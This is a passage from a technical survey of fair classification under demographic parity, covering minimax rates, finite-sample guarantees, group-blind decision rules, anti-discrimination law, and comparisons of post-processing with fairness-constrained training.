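The minimax rate describes how quickly any method can approach the best ε-fair rule as the number of labelled cases n grows. Statisticians judge each method by its worst case over a fixed class of populations, and the rate is how fast the best method's worst case shrinks with n. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives this rate for two groups and two labels.

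They measure a classifier by its excess error plus the multiplier times the amount by which its gap exceeds ε, which is the same idea as the fair-risk of Denis and colleagues. Their class has three main properties:

- The true score changes smoothly with the d features. A number σ measures how smoothly, and σ = 1 corresponds to the Lipschitz case.
- The features are spread out, without extreme concentrations or thin regions.
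- The share of people whose score is within a small distance v of their group's threshold is proportional to v^m. In the uniform-score population m = 1. A larger m means fewer people near the threshold.

When the tolerance binds and no sizeable share of people ties at the threshold, every method's worst case is at least a constant times

n^(−(m+1)σ/(2σ+d)) + n^(−(m+1)/(2m)).

The first term is the loss from errors in the learned scores, and it is also the known rate for classification without a fairness constraint. Scores learned from n cases are off by about n^(−σ/(2σ+d)). If the scores are off by η, people within about η of the threshold make up a share η^m of the population, so the argument that earlier gave a loss of order η² gives one of order η^(m+1) here.

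The other term is the price of placing the thresholds. A sample measures a group's acceptance rate with an error of about 1/√n. If few people have scores near the threshold, the rate hardly changes as the threshold moves, so the sample leaves the threshold uncertain by an amount v with v^m = 1/√n. The resulting loss is again v^(m+1), which is n^(−(m+1)/(2m)). (The preprint prints one of its two conditions on m with the exponent 1/m, which contradicts the other when m is above 1. The stated rate follows if that exponent is m.)

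For most data, error in the estimated scores limits accuracy more than error in the thresholds. With σ = 1, m = 1 and 20 features, halving the first term, which comes from the scores, takes about 2,000 times as much data, while halving the second, which comes from the thresholds, takes twice as much. The second term dominates only when m exceeds 1 + d/(2σ), which is 11 here. With m that large, halving the distance to a threshold would cut the number of people within that distance by a factor of more than 2,000, so almost no one would have a score near a threshold.

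The tolerance does not appear in the formula as a number, but it decides which formula applies and where m is measured:

- If a Bayes classifier already meets ε, the thresholds stay at 1/2. There is nothing to balance, the second term disappears, and m describes the people with scores near 1/2.
- If ε is small enough to matter, m describes the people near the shifted thresholds, such as 0.56 and 0.44 in the uniform-score population at ε = 0.1. Both terms apply.
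- If many people tie at a shifted threshold, the gap jumps from above ε to below it at that point. The jump makes the threshold easy to find, and the second term disappears again.

Zeng and colleagues also built a method, FairBayes-DDP+, whose worst case shrinks at this rate, so the bound cannot be improved except for its constant. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the scores in each group by fitting local polynomials, which are small curved surfaces fitted to nearby cases.
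2. Find the multiplier at which the gap in the sample falls to ε, and repeat this for targets slightly above and below ε. If the multiplier barely moves, treat the point as a jump and use the value found there.
3. Treat everyone whose estimated score is within a small distance of the threshold, the offset, as tied, because estimated scores seldom tie exactly even when the true ones do.
4. Accept the tied people with the probability that brings the gap to ε.

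On simulated data with ε = 0, the excess measure fell from 0.041 with 100 training cases to 0.010 with 800 and 0.002 with 12,800. On the Adult income data, with only age, years of education and weekly working hours as predictors, a tolerance of 0 gave a gap of 0.008 and an accuracy of 79.1%. A tolerance of 0.06 gave a gap of 0.054 and an accuracy of 80.0%, and a tolerance of 0.14 gave a gap of 0.135 and an accuracy of 80.8%.

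At exact parity, the transport method of Xian and colleagues had an accuracy of 79.0% on the same data, with the same gap of 0.008. In theory the two results should be close, because both methods estimate the same rule. The difference of a tenth of a point in accuracy may come from the scores, which the transport method estimated with a small neural network and FairBayes-DDP+ estimated with local polynomials.

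### Staying within the tolerance with a given sample

FairBayes-DDP+ can exceed the tolerance by an amount of order 1/√n, and the basic guarantee of Denis and colleagues has the same weakness. An organisation may want a stricter promise, that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most ε and not merely close to it. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, offered the first method with such a promise for any distribution of the data and any existing model:

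1. Score a labelled sample that played no part in training, and sort the scores within each group.
2. Consider pairs of thresholds, one per group, taken from the observed scores. If a threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, the share of the group's whole population below it follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, whatever the scores look like.
3. From the two Beta distributions, compute the probability that the true gap exceeds ε, and keep the pairs for which it is at most δ.
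4. Among those, use the pair with the fewest estimated errors.

For demographic parity, at least one pair of thresholds passes if each group has at least log(δ/2)/log(1 − ε) people, rounded up. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 36 people per group, whereas the high-probability theorem of Denis and colleagues requires 171,000 at a similar confidence. But 36 is only enough to certify thresholds at the highest score seen in each group, which reject almost everybody and have an error of about 48% in the uniform-score population. Certifying thresholds that accept about half of each group takes roughly 190 people per group by the normal approximation, and more if the rule is to use some of the tolerance instead of aiming at exact parity.

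The last step raises the error further. A pair picked because it looked best in the sample is more likely to have passed by luck, so Li and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of candidate pairs. With 1,000 people per group, 1,000 candidates and an overall failure probability of 5%, each pair must pass at 0.005%. In the uniform-score population, a single pair chosen in advance could aim for a gap of about 0.063. The correction lowers that to about 0.013, which raises the error from 29.4% to 29.9%.

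The FaiREE experiments tested equal opportunity and equalised odds, not demographic parity. On simulated data with heavy-tailed features, 1,000 cases and a tolerance of 0.08, the difference in true positive rates under the 2022 threshold method of Zeng and colleagues averaged 0.117 and exceeded 0.265 in the worst 5% of runs. Under FaiREE these figures were 0.028 and 0.073, but accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 66.3% for the older method. On the much larger Adult data, FaiREE kept the difference below a tolerance of 0.07 in 95% of runs, while under the older method it exceeded 0.140 in 5% of runs. Accuracy was 84.5% for FaiREE and 84.7% for the older method, so with enough data the guarantee barely reduced accuracy.

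Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, avoid dividing by the number of candidates. They compute a safety margin that covers sampling error for all values of the multiplier at once, then choose the smallest multiplier whose sample gap is at most ε minus the margin. The guarantee holds if ε is at least twice the margin.

The constants in their formula for the margin are so large that parity with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 would require about 57 million people per group. They say they did not look for the tightest margin. For a group-aware rule, applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to each group's acceptance rate gives a margin that requires about 3,500.

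Their bound on accuracy is more informative. Apart from errors in the scores, the excess error of the certified classifier is at most a constant times

multiplier × margin.

The accuracy lost by aiming below the tolerance is approximately the slope of the accuracy-parity curve times the safety margin. In the uniform-score population with 500 calibration cases per group, staying within 0.1 in 95% of samples meant aiming for a gap of 0.048, a margin of 0.052. The multiplier, which is the slope of the curve, is 0.06 at ε = 0.1, so the estimated loss is 0.31 percentage points. The actual loss is 0.37 points because the curve gets steeper as the gap shrinks.

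Hou and Zhang object that the measure used by Zeng and colleagues can understate how hard fair classification is. For a rule whose gap is below ε, that measure subtracts the multiplier times the unused tolerance. The cautious rule above would then have an excess of only 0.05 points, since the measure deducts the 0.31 points of error that the developer accepted to stay safely within the tolerance. The threshold term of the excess can shrink as fast as 1/n for a developer who may overshoot the tolerance slightly, but a developer who must stay within it incurs extra error of order 1/√n whenever the multiplier is above zero.

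For equal opportunity, Hou and Zhang prove that no method with this guarantee can do better than theirs, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that when ε is smaller than the order of the margin, every method with the guarantee has, on some populations, an excess error that does not shrink towards zero. The sample is then too small to distinguish a permitted gap from a larger one, so the developer can be sure of staying within the tolerance only with rules that give nearly everyone the same decision.

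## 2018 to 2026: decisions that may not use the group

The best ε-fair rule gives each group its own threshold, or its own set of shifts when there are more than two labels. Applying it requires using a person's group in the decision, which many organisations are not allowed to do. Researchers have therefore looked for the rule with the fewest errors among those that use only a person's other features.

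### What the law allows

American employment law is the clearest obstacle to using the group in decisions. Section 703(l) of the Civil Rights Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* (2011), forbids employers to "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids them to adjust the scores or "otherwise alter the results", which would cover adding a shift to one group's scores. It has no exception for changes that help a disadvantaged group.

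The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. Its main regulation stops most lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as collecting the records that mortgage lenders must keep. A lender may therefore lack the data needed to apply group thresholds.

The European Union restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. Its AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under conditions that include deleting it afterwards. An amendment that took effect in 2026 extended this permission to other AI systems. Permission to process the data does not determine whether the finished system may treat two groups differently.

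Lawyers disagree about how far the American bans reach. A written exam with one pass mark for men and another for women plainly violates section 703(l). A model that ranks CVs is a harder case, because it may not count as a test and a developer can change it before anyone applies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern of the results. But the Court added that an employer may consider how to design a test fairly before giving it. The legal scholar Pauline Kim concludes that an employer may revise a biased model for future applicants. On a stricter reading, any rule that takes race into account is intentional discrimination, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate impact leans toward this reading.

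### What hiding the group costs

A common compromise is to use the group when training a model but not when making decisions with it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) call such methods disparate learning processes in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* and argue that the methods lose accuracy without avoiding unequal treatment.

Their proof about accuracy uses the fact that, for given acceptance rates, the most accurate rule accepts the highest-scoring people in each group. A group-blind rule with the same rates can therefore be as accurate as this group-aware rule only if it accepts exactly the same people.

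When the other features reveal the group completely, a flexible enough model can reconstruct the group and apply separate thresholds without receiving the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues think such a rule should be at least as legally suspect as one that uses the group openly. They also point out that barring the group as an input rewards developers for adding features that predict the group but are irrelevant to the outcome.

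When the features only partly reveal the group, a rule that may not use the group can reorder people within a group by irrelevant traits. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, women had longer hair, and past hiring had depended only on experience. (The printed formula gives longer hair to the more experienced group, so one of its signs is probably reversed.) They then applied an existing training method that limits the difference in hiring rates without using sex as an input to the rule. The resulting rule almost equalised the rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whom experience alone would not have qualified.

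The effect was milder on real data. The researchers took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme and changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections, to imitate past bias. The features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The same training method turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other features resembled those of men. It could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds for each sex raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

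On five public datasets, the researchers compared the ratio of the protected group's rate to the other group's:

| Dataset | No constraint | Group-blind training | Group thresholds, same accuracy as group-blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

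Some of the difference comes from the training method. The method moved the ratio away from parity on the income and credit data, and accuracy on the credit data also fell from 82% to 74%. The best group-blind rule would not do that, so these figures overstate the loss caused by blindness itself.

### A threshold that moves with the estimated group

Menon and Williamson had already found the best group-blind rule for two labels. Here p(x) is the probability that a person with features x has label 1, and ρ(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group 1. As before, β is the penalty per unit of gap, and group 1 is assumed to have the higher acceptance rate without the penalty.

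Accepting the person still adds 1 − 2p(x) expected errors, but the rule can now only estimate the effect on the gap. With probability ρ(x) the person is in group 1, and accepting them widens the gap by 1/π₁. With probability 1 − ρ(x) they are in group −1, and accepting them narrows it by 1/π₋₁. The expected change is ρ(x)/π₁ − (1 − ρ(x))/π₋₁, which simplifies to (ρ(x) − π₁)/(π₁π₋₁). As with the group-aware rule, the total of errors and charge has to be negative, so the rule accepts when

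p(x) > 1/2 + β·(ρ(x) − π₁)/(2π₁π₋₁).

The threshold is higher for people who are more likely than average to belong to group 1, and lower for people who are less likely. If ρ(x) is always 0 or 1, the formula gives the two group-aware thresholds. For values in between, it gives the average of those two thresholds, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each group. If the features carry no information about the group, ρ(x) equals π₁ for everybody and the threshold stays at 1/2. No adjustment is needed in this case, because the two groups have the same distribution of features and any rule accepts them equally often.

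A developer trains one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, combines them with this formula, and can then change β without retraining either. Menon and Williamson tried this on a small German credit dataset, with age over 25 as the group. Their method was competitive with one that limits the gap during training, and had lower error where the gap had to be small.

### The uniform-score population without the group

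Suppose a rule for the uniform-score population with equal groups may use each person's score and hair length but not their group. Hair length has no bearing on the label. At every score, 80% of people in group 1 and 20% of those in group −1 have short hair.

Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common in both groups, so in that range only hair length indicates the group, and ρ is 0.8 for short hair and 0.2 for long. Scores above 0.8 occur only in group 1 and scores below 0.2 only in group −1. With groups of equal size, the threshold is 1/2 + 2β(ρ − 1/2), which is 0.5 + 0.6β for short hair and 0.5 − 0.6β for long. The gap is 0.25 − 0.9β, so reducing it to ε = 0.1 requires β = 1/6, which gives thresholds of 0.6 for short hair and 0.4 for long.

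This rule accepts 55% of group 1 and 45% of group −1, as the group-aware rule does, but its error rate is 30.0% instead of 29.2%. Out of every 1,000 members of group −1, it newly accepts 100 long-haired people with scores between 0.4 and 0.5 and newly rejects 25 short-haired people with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. So a member of the disadvantaged group with a score of 0.58 can be rejected while another with 0.42 is accepted. The group-aware rule changes only 75 decisions per 1,000 in that group, all from rejection to acceptance.

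The cost depends heavily on how well the clue identifies the group:

| What the rule sees | Error at ε = 0.1 | Error at exact parity |
|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 29.20% | 30.00% |
| Score and a clue that is right 90% of the time | 29.45% | 30.70% |
| Score and a clue that is right 80% of the time | 30.00% | 32.22% |
| Score only | 33.70% | 37.50% |

In the bottom row, the rule can narrow the gap only by changing decisions for people whose scores reveal their group. At ε = 0.1 it rejects everyone with a score between 0.80 and 0.86 and accepts everyone with a score between 0.14 and 0.20, while the threshold for everyone else stays at 1/2. As a result, it rejects a person with a score of 0.85 and accepts one with a score of 0.55.

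### Rankings that change with the standard

The same reversal occurs when a model predicts a number instead of a label. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied the most accurate group-blind prediction whose distribution is identical in two groups. They prove that it depends only on the ordinary prediction and on

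ρ(x)/π₁ − (1 − ρ(x))/π₋₁,

which is the expected change in the gap from accepting the person. They describe this as indirect disparate treatment, since the prediction relies on an estimate of the group. They also prove that it does not in general keep people in order. In the population with only scores, the best such prediction subtracts 0.4 from scores above 0.8 and adds 0.4 to scores below 0.2. Someone with a score of 0.95 therefore gets 0.55, while someone with 0.70 keeps 0.70.

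One might hope to compute this prediction once and then apply whatever cut-off is convenient. That works when the rule may see the group. Divol and Gaucher show that without the group it works only if the best classifiers are nested, meaning that nobody whom a lenient standard rejects would pass a stricter one. A small made-up example breaks the condition. Suppose 1,200 people apply for loans, 600 from each group, and there are four recognisable types:

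| Type | Members of group 1 | Members of group −1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0.60 |
| C | 300 | 200 | 0.55 |
| D | 200 | 300 | 0.10 |

A lender with a threshold of 1/2 would accept types A, B and C, which is 400 people from group 1 and 300 from group −1. Rejecting all of type A achieves exact parity with the fewest added errors, 20 in expectation, compared with 50 for rejecting type C. If the lender instead breaks even at a score of 0.58, it accepts only types A and B, 100 people from each group, and parity holds without any correction. Under parity, the lender therefore rejects type A at the lower threshold and accepts it at the higher one, so no single ranking of applicants can produce both sets of decisions. A lender that changes its threshold has to recompute the adjustment.

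### Many labels and many groups

With more than two labels, the group-blind rule follows from the group-aware one in the same way. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, prove that, if ties are rare enough, the best ε-fair rule is

h(x) = arg max_k [ p_k(x) − Σ_s ρ_s(x)·γ_{k,s}/π_s ],

where ρ_s(x) is the probability that the person belongs to group s and γ_{k,s} is the net shift for label k and group s, as in the rule of Denis and colleagues. When the group is known, one ρ_s is 1 and the others are 0, and the formula reduces to theirs. Otherwise each label's value is a linear function of the score and the group predictions.

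The earlier person has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the shifts are again 0.04, −0.02 and 0 for group 1 and the opposite for group −1. If the features carry no information about the group, the shifts cancel and the person gets label 1. As ρ₁ rises, the value of label 1 falls and that of label 2 rises, and the person gets label 2 once ρ₁ exceeds about 0.71.

Xian and Zhao's algorithm, LinearPost, trains one model to predict labels and another to predict groups, or a single model to predict both. It then solves a linear programme on unlabelled cases to find the shifts, and breaks ties with tiny random noise, as Denis and colleagues do. The groups of these cases need not be recorded either. The method also covers equal opportunity and equalised odds, for which the group model predicts group and label together.

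They tested it without access to the group on the Adult and COMPAS data, on census incomes with up to five groups and five labels, and on BiasBios. It usually gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness among the post-processing methods, most clearly with many labels. A competing method, which handles only two labels and searches a grid of shifts on labelled data, sometimes reached smaller fairness gaps but took far longer. Models given the group were generally more accurate and usually had smaller gaps after adjustment.

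### When the group predictions are wrong

A group-aware rule can meet its tolerance even when its scores are poor. A group-blind rule that sets its shifts from predicted groups cannot rely on this, because it also has to estimate the gap. In the hair-length example, suppose the developer's model assumes the clue is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. The developer then expects thresholds of 0.575 and 0.425 to give a gap of 0.10, but the real gap is 0.1375.

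Xian and Zhao bound this excess by η, the average over people of |ρ̂_s(x)/π̂_s − ρ_s(x)/π_s| for the group s where that average is largest. Hats mark estimates. The gap is therefore at most ε + η. In the example, η is 0.15, so the bound on the gap is 0.25, well above its actual value.

The bound can be much tighter if the group predictions are calibrated, meaning that among people with the same scores and the same predictions, each group is as common as predicted. A crude group model can satisfy this. For example, predicting 0.8 for everyone with short hair does not harm parity if 80% of them, at every score, are in group 1, even if other features could have separated them further. A cruder group model lowers the classifier's accuracy instead. When Xian and Zhao calibrated their models on labelled data, the parity gap, the accuracy or both often improved, though not on every dataset.

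Wrong group predictions can also reduce accuracy, especially at small tolerances. The extra error is at most 2η/(ε + η), which is 18 percentage points when η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and this bound grows as ε shrinks. It is a worst case, but Xian and Zhao give an example at or near exact parity where the loss does grow this way, up to a constant factor.

If a developer knows the true groups in the calibration sample, a simpler remedy is to use them to measure the gap and adjust β until the gap is small enough. The law may allow this even where it forbids group-specific thresholds, because the finished rule does not use the group.

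### Several attributes at once

Parity for sex, ethnicity and age separately does not ensure parity for their combinations. If a firm accepts 80% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of black men and 80% of black women, and the four groups are equally large, then men, women, white people and black people all have an acceptance rate of 60%. The rates for the four groups still differ by up to 40 percentage points.

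Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, treat each combination as a group of its own. For two labels and demographic parity, their rule simplifies to accepting a person when

p(x) > 1/2 − Λ + Σ_m λ_m·ρ_m(x)/π_m,

where λ_m is the multiplier for group m, which can be negative, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers. This is again a threshold that depends on the estimated group. For separate parity on each attribute, the sum runs over the groups of every attribute in turn.

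The number of multipliers grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combined groups, and some of them will be tiny in any sample. Yang and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, measure each group's distance from the overall rate, so their tolerance of 0.1 allows a parity gap of up to 0.2.

They also derive a version for ratios, which is closer to the four-fifths rule. It applies to rejection rates as well as approval rates, so the lender with approval rates of 99% and 95% would fail it at a level of 0.8, because its rejection rates are 1% and 5%. Their theorem has one slip. It allows any decision for people exactly at the threshold, which can break the tolerance when many people tie there.

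In tests on Adult and COMPAS with sex and race, their methods gave a better trade-off than the alternatives in most cases, particularly when the rule could not use the group. The difference between group-aware and group-blind rules was larger on COMPAS, which they attribute to the dataset's small size. They found the multipliers by grid search between −1 and 1. They give no guarantee about the gap on new cases.

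### A randomised rule with a guarantee

The randomised rule of Chzhen and colleagues, with its temperature T, also works without the group. Its algorithm, COPT, finds the multipliers from a stream of unlabelled cases:

1. Estimate the label probabilities and group probabilities from labelled data, with any method.
2. Give each combination of label and group two multipliers, one for the upper limit on its rate and one for the lower.
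3. For each unlabelled case, compute the rule's current label probabilities. Raise each multiplier whose limit the case pushes against, lower the others, and set any that would turn negative to zero.
4. Work in rounds. Each round adds a pull towards the previous round's answer, and the pull doubles in strength every time.

The rounds matter because the slope of the function the algorithm minimises equals the violation of the limits. A search can get close to the minimum value while the slope, and so the gap, is still too large. The pull helps make the slope small.

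With N unlabelled cases, the expected violation is at most the error in the group predictions plus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of the data, provided the tolerance is above zero. If the rule can use the group, the error in the group predictions essentially disappears. The bound on the rule's error includes the errors in the scores and a term of 2T·log K for the randomness. With two labels and the theoretical choice of T, about 8·log₂(N)/N, the randomness term is 0.2 percentage points for 100,000 cases but 13 points for 800 cases.

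The experiments were closer to the smaller figure. Chzhen and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 people from the Adult data, with sex as the group, and on the Communities and Crime data, which Denis and colleagues had also used to test theirs. They used 40% of each dataset to train two logistic regressions, 40% for the adjustment and 20% for testing, and repeated this ten times. They set T to about 0.02, roughly a fifth of what the theory prescribes for a sample of that size. They also found that passing over the unlabelled cases more than once could help.

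Chzhen and colleagues plotted their results alongside those of two versions of Fairlearn's training method, one using only the training data and the other also using the data set aside for adjustment. They conclude that their general method adapts very well to parity, but they report no figures for the gap or the error. Each test had only about 400 cases, too few to measure a gap to within a few hundredths.

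## 2017 to 2026: comparisons with fairness imposed during training

Post-processing adjusts a model after it has been trained. A developer who controls the training can instead look for the best model among those that meet the tolerance. For years, researchers often compared the two approaches at different tolerances and with different underlying models, which made it hard to tell which one loses less accuracy.

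### Training as a game

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) introduced a well-known training method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. It turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training runs that weight some cases more than others, so it works with any training algorithm that accepts weights. It needs each person's group during training but not afterwards.

Their tolerance c limits how far each group's acceptance rate can be from the overall rate. With two groups, the acceptance rates can therefore differ by at most c divided by the larger group's share of the population, which is 2c for equal groups and about 1.1c when one group makes up 90% of the population.

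The algorithm is a game between a learner, which picks classifiers, and a constraint-setter, which picks multipliers. The learner tries to minimise its error plus the charges for breaking the limits, and the constraint-setter tries to maximise the same total:

1. The constraint-setter gives each limit a multiplier. The multipliers can add up to at most a fixed number B.
2. The learner trains the classifier with the lowest total at those multipliers.
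3. The constraint-setter raises the multipliers of the limits that this classifier breaks and lowers the others.
4. The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by departing from its average choice so far. The result is a randomised mixture, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each person.

In step 2, the multipliers become weights on the training cases. In the uniform-score population with equal groups, the best rule for ε = 0.1 charges 0.12 for accepting a member of group 1 and gives a credit of 0.12 for accepting a member of group −1. The weight of a case is the difference between the cost of accepting the person and the cost of rejecting them:

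| Training case | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, label 1 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Group 1, label 0 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Group −1, label 1 | −0.12 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Group −1, label 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |

A model that takes group membership as an input and fits these weighted data perfectly accepts members of group 1 with a true score above 0.56 and members of group −1 with a true score above 0.44. Post-processing gives the same rule. The order of the steps can change the rule when the model is too simple to learn the true scores.

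Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee covers such simple models. For most common families of models, the mixture's error exceeds that of the best mixture within the tolerance by an amount of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. Each group's rate can miss its limit by about 1/B plus a similar amount based on that group's number of cases. Their worst-case bound on the number of rounds is very loose, allowing 2.6 billion training runs for two groups with ν = 0.01 and B = 100. The theory also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round, which real training algorithms do only approximately.

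A developer who doesn't want random decisions can try a grid of multipliers and keep the single classifier with the best balance of error and parity gap. The grid has one dimension for two groups but three for four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues think requires too much computation.

"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" (2018) tested its game-based training method at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 on Adult, COMPAS, the bar exam results of about 20,600 law students and a Dutch census sample of about 60,400 people. Within statistical uncertainty, the method matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Post-processing left gaps that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it sometimes made more errors than the game-based method did at similarly small gaps. The tests used post-processing only to aim for exact parity,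 so they do not show how it would have done at looser tolerances.

### A model that cannot be repaired

Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to impose fairness during training. In their example, half of people have a true label of 1, and the developer knows each person's group and one yes/no feature. Suppose the group matches the label for 90% of people, the feature matches it for 80%, and the group and the feature are independent given the label.

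If the model can use only one input, the group is the most accurate choice. The model then accepts all of group 1 and none of group −1 and is wrong for 10% of people. Its output depends only on a person's group, so a correction cannot distinguish two members of the same group. To satisfy equalised odds, the corrected model has to accept both groups at the same rate, which makes it wrong half the time. A model that used only the feature would satisfy equalised odds with an error of 20%.

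The same failure occurs if the model can use both inputs but returns only a yes or no, because the group outweighs the feature whenever they disagree. Returning scores would avoid this. The true probability of a yes is 97% or 69% in group 1, depending on the feature, and 31% or 3% in group −1. Post-processing these probabilities reaches the 20% error, as Hardt and colleagues' result about Bayes scores implies.

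Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues considered only equalised odds. The same population can also be solved under demographic parity:

| Error rate | Equalised odds | Exact parity | Parity gap of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the best one-input model | 50% | 50% | 46.0% |
| Best mixture of one-input models | 20% | 42.7% | 38.0% |

The advantage of training under the constraint shrinks from 30 points to about 8, because parity forces any method to make many errors when 90% of one group and 10% of the other have a true label of 1. At exact parity, the best mixture uses the feature for about two thirds of people. For the rest, it accepts group −1 and rejects group 1. Solving the game can produce such a mixture, but so can training a model on the feature alone and then correcting it with a separate acceptance probability for each group and prediction. In this example, much of the loss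 in accuracy occurs because the model relies on the group instead of the other information before the correction.

Woodworth, Srebro and colleagues recommend combining the approaches by training under a loose fairness constraint on half of the data, then correcting the model with the other half. If the trained model's error rates differ between groups by at most α, making them equal adds at most α to the error. The correction also helps with sampling error, because the violation that remains after training can grow with the complexity of the model family, while the bound on the violation after correction does not depend on that complexity.

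### Undoing the constraint

Cruz and Hardt, who replied with experiments, saw two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers usually post-processed classifiers to exact equality between groups, while the competing methods left some difference. The methods also started from different models, so one could perform better simply because its starting model predicted better.

To remove both problems, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes the scores of any model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and finds the threshold for each group that minimizes errors, with no fairness constraint. The weighted training in the first table is an example. A person with a true score of 0.5 gets 0.44 from the weighted model if they belong to group 1 and 0.56 if they belong to group −1. Using these scores as the groups' thresholds restores the Bayes classifier.

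Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods: gradient-boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone and combined with two methods that change the data and three that act during training, including the game and the grid search of Agarwal and colleagues. They trained each method with 50 random settings in each of 11 scenarios, for a total of 11,000 models. Ten scenarios used five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million people, once with four racial groups and once with two. The eleventh used a medical survey of about 49,000 people.

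In each scenario they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate one. They post-processed only this model, at every tolerance in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with the 1,000 original models on separate test data. In every scenario, the post-processed model was at least as accurate as all the others at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals.

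Fairness training may still have helped. With four groups, the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks was one that Cruz and Hardt had trained with a method designed for fairness and then unprocessed. They suggest that such methods may produce better scores partly because they use more computation. The game took ten to a hundred times as long as training the base model, while solving the linear programme for post-processing usually took a few seconds.

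The size of the disparity depended heavily on how the researchers defined the groups. On the income task, the most accurate model's error rates differed by up to 0.38 between four groups but by only 0.16 between two. With two groups, the most accurate unadjusted model had a disparity within 0.1 on four of the five tasks and within 0.01 on two, so such tasks are of little use for comparing fairness methods.

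### What carries over to demographic parity

All of these experiments measured equalised odds, but Cruz and Hardt point out that post-processing works for any oblivious criterion, including demographic parity. They attribute their result mainly to boosted trees, which probably give nearly correct probabilities on large tabular datasets. If so, the result should hold for parity too, since the best ε-fair rule also needs only correct scores and the group. It might not hold for small datasets, where the scores may be less accurate. The confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide, and Cruz and Hardt note that its scores may be further from the true probabilities. They did not test images or text.

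The result also assumes that the decision rule is allowed to use group membership, since a group-blind rule depends on good group predictions as well as good scores. For demographic parity itself, Denis and colleagues compared their method with Fairlearn's on only two small datasets.

### Training and post-processing from the same theory

Zeng and colleagues derived a pre-processing, a training and a post-processing method from the same formula for the best rule. The post-processing method sets the group thresholds directly. The training method weights errors so that the model reaches those thresholds, as in the weighted example. The pre-processing method resamples the training data so that an ordinary model reaches them too.

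For the uniform-score population and ε = 0.1, the resampling multiplies the number of positives in group 1 by 0.44 and the number of negatives by 0.56, and swaps these factors in group −1. The share of positives falls from 60% to 54.1% in group 1 and rises from 40% to 45.9% in group −1. Reweighing always makes the two shares equal.

The developer has to retrain the model at each step of the search for the right amount of resampling. The published algorithm measures the gap on the original training cases, so overfitting could distort this measurement, as in the random-forest test of Denis and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues tested their three methods against six others, two of each kind, and report that theirs compare favourably.

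In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended the game to many labels under the name OptFair. Each round takes a few steps of ordinary training and then updates the multipliers, instead of training a complete model. They also built the post-processing version with a temperature, described earlier. The table shows results for both group-blind versions at a tolerance of 0.001, averaged over three runs. The gap here is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

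| Dataset | Accuracy, training | Gap, training | Accuracy, post-processing | Gap, post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 0.005 | 83.2% | 0.005 |
| Exam results (ENEM) | 29.6% | 0.019 | 27.5% | 0.006 |
| Census incomes | 47.0% | 0.026 | 44.3% | 0.055 |
| Celebrity photographs | 71.5% | 0.016 | 73.8% | 0.017 |

Imposing fairness during training gave both higher accuracy and a smaller gap than post-processing only on the census incomes. Post-processing was more accurate on Adult and the photographs, with nearly the same gaps, and on the exam results it was two points less accurate but had a much smaller gap. Every gap was at least four times the tolerance, and one was 55 times the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues did not recalibrate the scores or group predictions before post-processing, which had often improved Xian and Zhao's results, so the post-processing figures may understate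 what a careful developer could achieve.

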